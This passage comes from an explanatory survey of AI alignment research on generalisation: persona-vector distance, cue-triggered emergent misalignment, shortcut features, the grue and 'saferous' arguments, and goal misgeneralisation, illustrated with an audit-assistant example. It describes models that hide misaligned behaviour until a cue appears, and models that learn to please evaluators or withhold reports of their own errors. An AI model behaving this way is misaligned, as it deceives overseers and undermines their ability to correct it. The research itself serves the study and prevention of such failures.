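For example, Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned them in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With three other training prompts, the averages were 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others.

To predict before training how narrow a behaviour would stay, Zhao and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through the original model under each prompt and averaged the activations to get the prompt's "persona vector". Unlike the persona vectors used for values, this one isn't a difference between two kinds of response. They then measured its distance from the vector for the default persona, which is how the model behaves with no added system prompt. Behaviours trained under more distant prompts tended to stay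 narrower, with an average rank correlation of 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The proposed explanation is that the default persona influences the model under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts, while training under an unusual prompt mostly changes something specific to that prompt.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by moving one prompt closer to the default. Before training the behaviour, they taught the model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. The distance fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014, and the narrowness of cheating on coding tests fell from 18.5 points to about zero. But for goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so distance can't be the whole explanation. They recommend using distance only to compare training prompts,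 not to predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

They also developed a way to limit spread by penalizing changes to the model's responses under the default prompt. In one reinforcement learning experiment, this cut cheating from 42–55%, depending on the test prompt, to at most 0.2%. A developer who wants honesty to spread should instead train it under the default prompt or something close to it. This is an extrapolation, since none of the four behaviours was a moral one like honesty.

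### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Context can also hide what a model has learned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) returned to the models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Several proposed remedies, such as mixing the bad data with harmless data or adding harmless training afterwards, worked on the usual test questions. The researchers then added cues that recalled the bad training data.

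| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of preparing a class | near zero | 7.1% |
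| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | "Fishing trip" instead of "road trip", in one question | 0% | 8.7% |

The harmless chat in the first two rows taught the models little more than to behave well in ordinary chat. Harmless training afterwards worked better, removing nearly all the misalignment even with the cue. In the fourth row, a legitimate reason for the insecure code prevented broad misalignment in GPT-4.1 only when the questions did not resemble the training requests, and it had almost no such effect in GPT-4o. This limits the earlier finding that such a reason prevents broad misalignment.

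Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look acceptable, so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that teaches a model to answer questions as Hitler would, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when given the training instruction. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has similar wording but the opposite meaning. A different inoculation prompt had a much narrower effect, so these results may not be typical.

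### Balancing incidental features

Developers can create such cues by accident because they assemble the later stages of training from many separate datasets, each with its own purpose and style. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied what models learn from the style. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

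The causes are easier to find in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for. Murray and colleagues traced this with a program that works backwards from a failure:

1. A language model describes ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training response.
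2. The program finds the 1,000 response features most similar to the unwanted behaviour.
3. It counts which prompt features most often accompany those responses.
4. Of the features in the prompt that caused the failure, it picks the one with the highest count.

The answer for the unwanted code was formal and elaborate vocabulary, with a count of 831. This partly addresses the objection that nobody knows which dimensions a model uses, but only after someone has noticed a failure.

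About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model learned to reject true premises in the same format too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new versions with added questions about real inventions, answered correctly. These versions rejected fewer true premises and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The added examples looked like the old ones but required a different response, so the format no longer predicted the answer.

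### A training set for the audit assistant

The audit firm's original examples all involve the same kind of record, an error made by somebody else, and a supervisor who welcomes the report. More examples like these would add little, so the firm could instead vary the three features separately, as in this small design.

| Record | Whose error | Supervisor's attitude | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
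| Company accounts | A clerk's | Welcomes the report | Report it |
| Company accounts | The assistant's | Would rather not know | Report it |
| Tax return | A clerk's | Would rather not know | Report it |
| Tax return | The assistant's | Welcomes the report | Report it |
| Either | None, but an entry looks odd | Either | Say that the entry is correct |

The assistant can no longer tell whose error it is from the type of record or the supervisor's attitude. The last row serves the same purpose as the real inventions in Murray and colleagues' experiment. Without it, the assistant might learn to report an error in every record it sees. The examples of the assistant's errors should come from its own earlier work. If the firm inserts errors and labels them as the assistant's, the assistant may learn to respond to the label.

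The firm could also add training examples in which the assistant gives advice. An employee might ask whether to tell a displeased manager about a mistake in last month's figures, and the assistant would explain why the manager needs to know. The employee's situation has the same structure as the assistant's own hardest case. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the firm should put more effort into the quality of the answers than into their number. Even with this training, the assistant won't report its own errors if it doesn't notice them.

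It would also make sense to avoid using the same distinctive prompt, such as "You are the accounts checker for the northern office", in every example, because Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that honest reporting might then not extend to other prompts.

The firm deliberately leaves hospital logs out of the training data so that it can use them as a test. It should run that test with several system prompts, including some that resemble the original training, where reports were always welcome. If the assistant fails and the firm adds hospital logs to the training data, a later success on hospital logs won't show that honest reporting extends to new kinds of record. The firm would need to test that with a different kind of record, perhaps a building inspection.

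## Why overlap cannot settle which concept or goal was learned

The audit firm can vary whose error it is, who wants to hear about it and what kind of record it appears in. But some features will stay the same throughout any training set the firm builds, and the assistant may have learned a rule that depends on one of them. Philosophers discussed this problem long before neural networks were common.

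### Green, grue and "saferous"

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

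Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply this to AI safety. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. E can be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in deployment, such as "the supervisor welcomes the report". A developer who rewards safe responses in training also rewards saferous ones, because during training the two are the same. Ebtekar and colleagues add that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, can be seen as introducing such a condition.

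A measure of overlap compares the situations in training with those in deployment. The situations are the same whether the model learned "safe" or "saferous", so the measure has the same value in both cases. Measures that use the model's own activations are a partial exception, because they also carry information about the model.

### What the no-free-lunch result shows

The counting argument behind no-free-lunch theorems leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a function has $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and a learner has seen the right output for $m$ of the inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit everything it has seen. For any unseen input, each possible output comes from exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions.

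In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, the inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does 0 go to? Most people would say 0, because the function seems to return its input. But the function

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

also fits all three examples, and it sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and they divide evenly between the 19 possible answers. Whatever the learner answers, it will be wrong for 18 out of every 19 of them.

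Experience with earlier problems does not remove the difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures each born with a fixed function. A creature survives a day only if its function gives the right output for that day's input. After three days, all the survivors have functions that give the right outputs for the inputs 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of these survivors will survive the fourth day. Selection can favour simple functions only if they were more common to begin with.

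The theorem gives every function equal weight, and nearly all of those functions have no pattern. The world seems to have many patterns, so the theorem does not show that learning fails in practice. It also concerns whether a learner will be right, not what the learner will do. Someone who knows that a learner always picks the polynomial of lowest degree can forecast that it will answer 0, even if they don't know the true function.

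### Simple in whose language?

Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the vocabulary, which weakens the usual reply to Goodman that we should prefer the simplest rule that fits. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", and might find that as contrived as we find "grue".

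The same trouble affects mathematical versions of simplicity. The function that returns its input belongs to a small family, the 361 straight lines. But the cubic above also belongs to a family of 361 functions, those that start with $x^3 - 4x^2$ and differ only in the last two terms. That family looks tailor-made to us, but counting its members doesn't distinguish it from the straight lines. Preferring polynomials of low degree doesn't work in general either, since it does badly on ordinary functions such as rounding down to the nearest ten. One can describe any preference among hypotheses as a preference for simplicity in some language.

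Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace simplicity with accessibility, which depends on what a learner already has. They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest instruction that would retrieve it. The words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who has memorized *Hamlet*, but someone with no access to the text would have to be sent the whole play.

This helps to show which versions of "saferous" deserve attention. Suppose a learner halves the prior probability of a rule for every extra bit needed to state it. "Saferous" is longer than "safe" by the number of bits $\ell$ that it takes to add the condition E. Both rules predict the training data perfectly, so after training the odds are still

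$$\frac{P(\text{saferous})}{P(\text{safe})} = 2^{-\ell}$$

If E is an arbitrary date that takes 20 bits to specify, the odds are about one in a million. If E is something the learner already represents, such as whether anyone could check the answer, it might take only 3 bits, which makes the odds one in eight. More training data in which E always holds doesn't change the odds, but a single example in which E fails can eliminate one of the rules. These figures are invented, and real networks don't calculate this way, though Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that networks have a similar bias.

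They also prove that, in one sense, nobody can do much better than an ideal learner of this kind. The ideal learner, $M^q$, mixes the predictions of all possible programs, giving more weight to shorter ones, and has access to all the background information $q$. For any data $x$ and any rival predictor with code $p$,

$$\text{loss}(M^q, x) - \text{loss}(p, x) \le I^q(p : x) + \text{constant}$$

where $I^q(p:x)$ is the information about the data that the rival's code contains beyond what is in $q$. In other words, a rival can do much better only if someone has already built part of the answer into it. No computer can run the ideal learner, and the bound applies only to predictions given as probabilities, so it doesn't cover an assistant that must either report an error or not. Nor does the bound imply that the ideal learner will be right. If it would also learn "saferous" from the firm's data,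 a better algorithm won't help and the firm needs to supply more information.

Simplicity sometimes favours the wrong rule. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that deep learning's bias towards simple functions encourages networks to rely on shortcuts, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. "Move right" is a simpler goal than "get the coin", at least for an agent that sees only pixels. For the audit assistant, "give supervisors reports they welcome" may be no harder to represent than "report every error", because the underlying language model was trained on a great deal of text about pleasing people.

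### A lemma about ambiguous goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this argument for goals. Their lemma has three assumptions:

1. In every training situation, exactly the same policies are best for the intended goal and for some other goal.
2. In some other situation, every policy that is best for the other goal does very badly by the intended one.
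3. For all the developers know, their training method could produce any agent that behaves optimally in training.

These assumptions imply that training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. An agent that pursues the other goal perfectly everywhere also behaves optimally in training, by the first assumption. The training method could therefore produce it, by the third assumption, and it would do very badly in some new situation, by the second.

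The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to assuming that the developers have no idea which of the successful agents they will get. The "may" in the conclusion reflects that ignorance, and the lemma gives no probability. If a training method were known to nearly always produce agents with the intended goal, this assumption would be false in practice, even though the training data would be just as ambiguous.

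The first assumption is also strict, and goals can misgeneralize even when it doesn't hold. Shah and colleagues' agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although its training rewards were enough to distinguish the two goals.

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty, which they define as giving the answer the agent itself considers most probable. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and every label they give is right. The model may learn to judge whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineers would think. The two give different answers only when a bug is too subtle for the engineers to find. The lemma implies that even perfect feedback in training can produce a model that predicts the engineers' opinion.

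If the feedback contains mistakes that the model can learn to predict, the training data favour the wrong behaviour rather than merely failing to rule it out. Under some technical conditions, every agent that earns the highest possible reward must give the evaluator's answer when that differs from the agent's own best guess. For example, if the audit firm's supervisors consistently mark a certain kind of lease error as correct, an assistant that maximizes its reward will learn not to report it.

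### Evidence that could separate the goals

Developers can avoid the problem the lemma describes in several ways. For example, they can add training situations in which the two goals require different actions, as in the versions of CoinRun that moved the coin. To do this, they have to think of the difference first and know which action is right.

Better tools can provide that knowledge. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had only inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An auditor can likewise check a hidden balance by phoning the bank to confirm it.

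Developers can also study how other models generalize after similar training. This addresses the third assumption because it shows which of the possible agents a training method tends to produce.

Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide feedback. Two models that behave identically in training may still represent the situation differently. The firm could find the activations that represent the supervisor's attitude, change them, and see whether the assistant still reports the error. If it stops, its reporting depends on whether the supervisor welcomes it. This evidence also has to generalize, though. If the firm calibrated an honesty detector only on cases people can check, the detector might be detecting agreement with people instead.

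### Listing the possible extensions

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes that the AI system should resolve some of the ambiguity itself. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of a system that gets rewards for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. Later it gains the ability to change the writing and can produce a sad face labelled "happy", so two features that always appeared together no longer do. Armstrong calls this model splintering, and the task of extending the old concept to the new situation concept extrapolation.

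The system should detect the split and generate several candidates for what the reward meant, such as "smiling faces" and "the word happy". Armstrong and colleagues later treated CoinRun similarly, as a problem of learning several reward hypotheses.

A picture has too many features for the system to list every candidate concept, so it needs a way to choose among them. Armstrong suggests using unlabelled examples from the new situation. Suppose the training images show either two stacked zeros, labelled "zero", or two stacked ones, labelled "one". If the new images show a zero above a one, the relevant candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. If the new images instead join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, different candidates become relevant.

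For the audit assistant, at least three goals fit the original training examples.

| Situation | Report every error | Report other people's errors | Give welcome reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's error, report welcome (training) | Report | Report | Report |
| Assistant's error, report welcome | Report | Say nothing | Report |
| Clerk's error, report unwelcome | Report | Report | Say nothing |
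| Assistant's error, report unwelcome | Report | Say nothing | Say nothing |

Choosing by majority vote would be a mistake, because in the last row two of the three goals would lead to saying nothing, but the firm wants the third goal.

Armstrong suggests combining the candidate goals conservatively, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores, so that an option that is terrible under any one goal does badly overall. Suppose the assistant can report the error, say nothing, or ask the firm what to do. Each goal's scores, which are invented, are 1 for the action it favors, 0.1 for the opposite action and 0.6 for asking.

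| Option in the last row | Sum of scores | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 1.2 | −4.61 |
| Say nothing | 2.1 | −2.30 |
| Ask the firm | 1.8 | −1.53 |

Saying nothing scores higher under simple addition, but asking scores higher with the logarithms. The assistant would have to ask someone other than the displeased supervisor. It would also have to notice the split, which it might not be able to do from unlabelled records, because a medication log doesn't show whether anyone wants to hear about mistakes in it.

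Armstrong said on AXRP that conservative combination is a placeholder and not a full method. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected with a version of "grue", in which a person might want a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Past that length, this goal is the exact opposite of always wanting a high balance, so no compromise satisfies both. Armstrong replied that the system should ignore such reversals unless it has some evidence for them, as people do in empirical matters.

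That is sensible advice, but it also favors some hypotheses over others, so concept extrapolation relies on the kind of tie-breaker discussed above. The advice helps rule out hypotheses based on the length of the blockchain, which nobody has reason to think matters, but it does not rule out "give welcome reports", because supervisors' approval plausibly did influence the rewards.

### Must a model match the mechanism?

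In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter condition, that a model generalizes beyond its training range only if its representation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. Structural equivalence means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to the mechanism's and preserve the same relations for every possible input, not just for inputs like those in training.

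The clearest example uses two simple functions, $|x|$ and $x^2$. A network built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, can only compute functions made of straight pieces. When trained on $|x|$, which has two such pieces, it can recover the function and continue it indefinitely with almost no error. When trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, it fits well inside that range but continues in a straight line outside it. The output of a network with another type of unit also grew roughly linearly, reaching about 1,100 at $x = 200$ instead of 40,000.

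To learn a function, a network must be able to represent it, and the training data must show which function it is. A ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data covers only three of them, the network can't learn the other forty-seven.

As a general claim about generalization, the criterion is too strong. Image classifiers in BREEDS correctly labeled more than half of the pictures of unseen subclasses, far above chance, though they presumably hadn't captured exactly what makes something a bear. Rocha and colleagues mention a network that stays close to the true function without matching the mechanism, because the function and the network's output both level off. They reply that high accuracy isn't exactness, and that a counterexample would need exact agreement on a deliberately difficult test. But if "generalizes" means "agrees exactly everywhere", the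 criterion is close to true by definition, and it doesn't predict how well an inexact model will do.

Overlap also doesn't settle which mechanism to match. Rewarding safe responses and rewarding saferous responses would generate the same training data, and a model could represent either process exactly.

Two of their narrower ideas are more useful for forecasting. One is to trace which parts of a system each output depends on. If the assistant adds up columns with a calculator program, the totals will be right for accounts of any length. But the trained network still determines whether the assistant reports an error, so correct reporting isn't guaranteed in the same way.

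The training data can determine the answer to a test question even when the question is far from that data. In an experiment with a wave-like function, a model that had recovered the exact rule identified 56.3% of distant test questions as having answers the training data already determined. Groups of neural networks were confidently wrong on those questions, and methods based on distance rated the same questions as the most uncertain. Whether the data determine an answer also depends on which rules one is willing to consider.

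### No guarantee does not mean no forecast

The arguments from "grue" to Friedl and colleagues' lemma show that overlap and good behaviour in training can't guarantee that a model learned the intended rule, because other rules could also fit the data. But a forecaster may still do better than guessing by judging which rules are likely, without having to exclude every alternative.

To judge which concept or goal was learned, a forecaster needs to know something about the learner as well as the situations. Brown and Young's maze model worked because they measured which features one kind of network tends to value, and the measurements held for training sequences they had not used. No-free-lunch arguments apply here too, but they don't rule out good forecasts. The next agent could differ from all the earlier ones, just as tomorrow's sunrise could differ from all the earlier sunrises, and we still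 forecast sunrises very well.

These forecasts are less useful against people trying to make a model fail. A developer may correctly predict that a model will behave safely in 99.9% of ordinary conversations, but someone looking for a jailbreak will search for the remaining 0.1%.

Forecasts about cases that people can't judge are also hard to check. The audit firm can plant errors in hospital logs and count how many the assistant reports. But the firm has no list of the genuine errors that only the assistant can find, so when the assistant reports nothing, the firm can't tell whether there was no error or the assistant found one and didn't report it.
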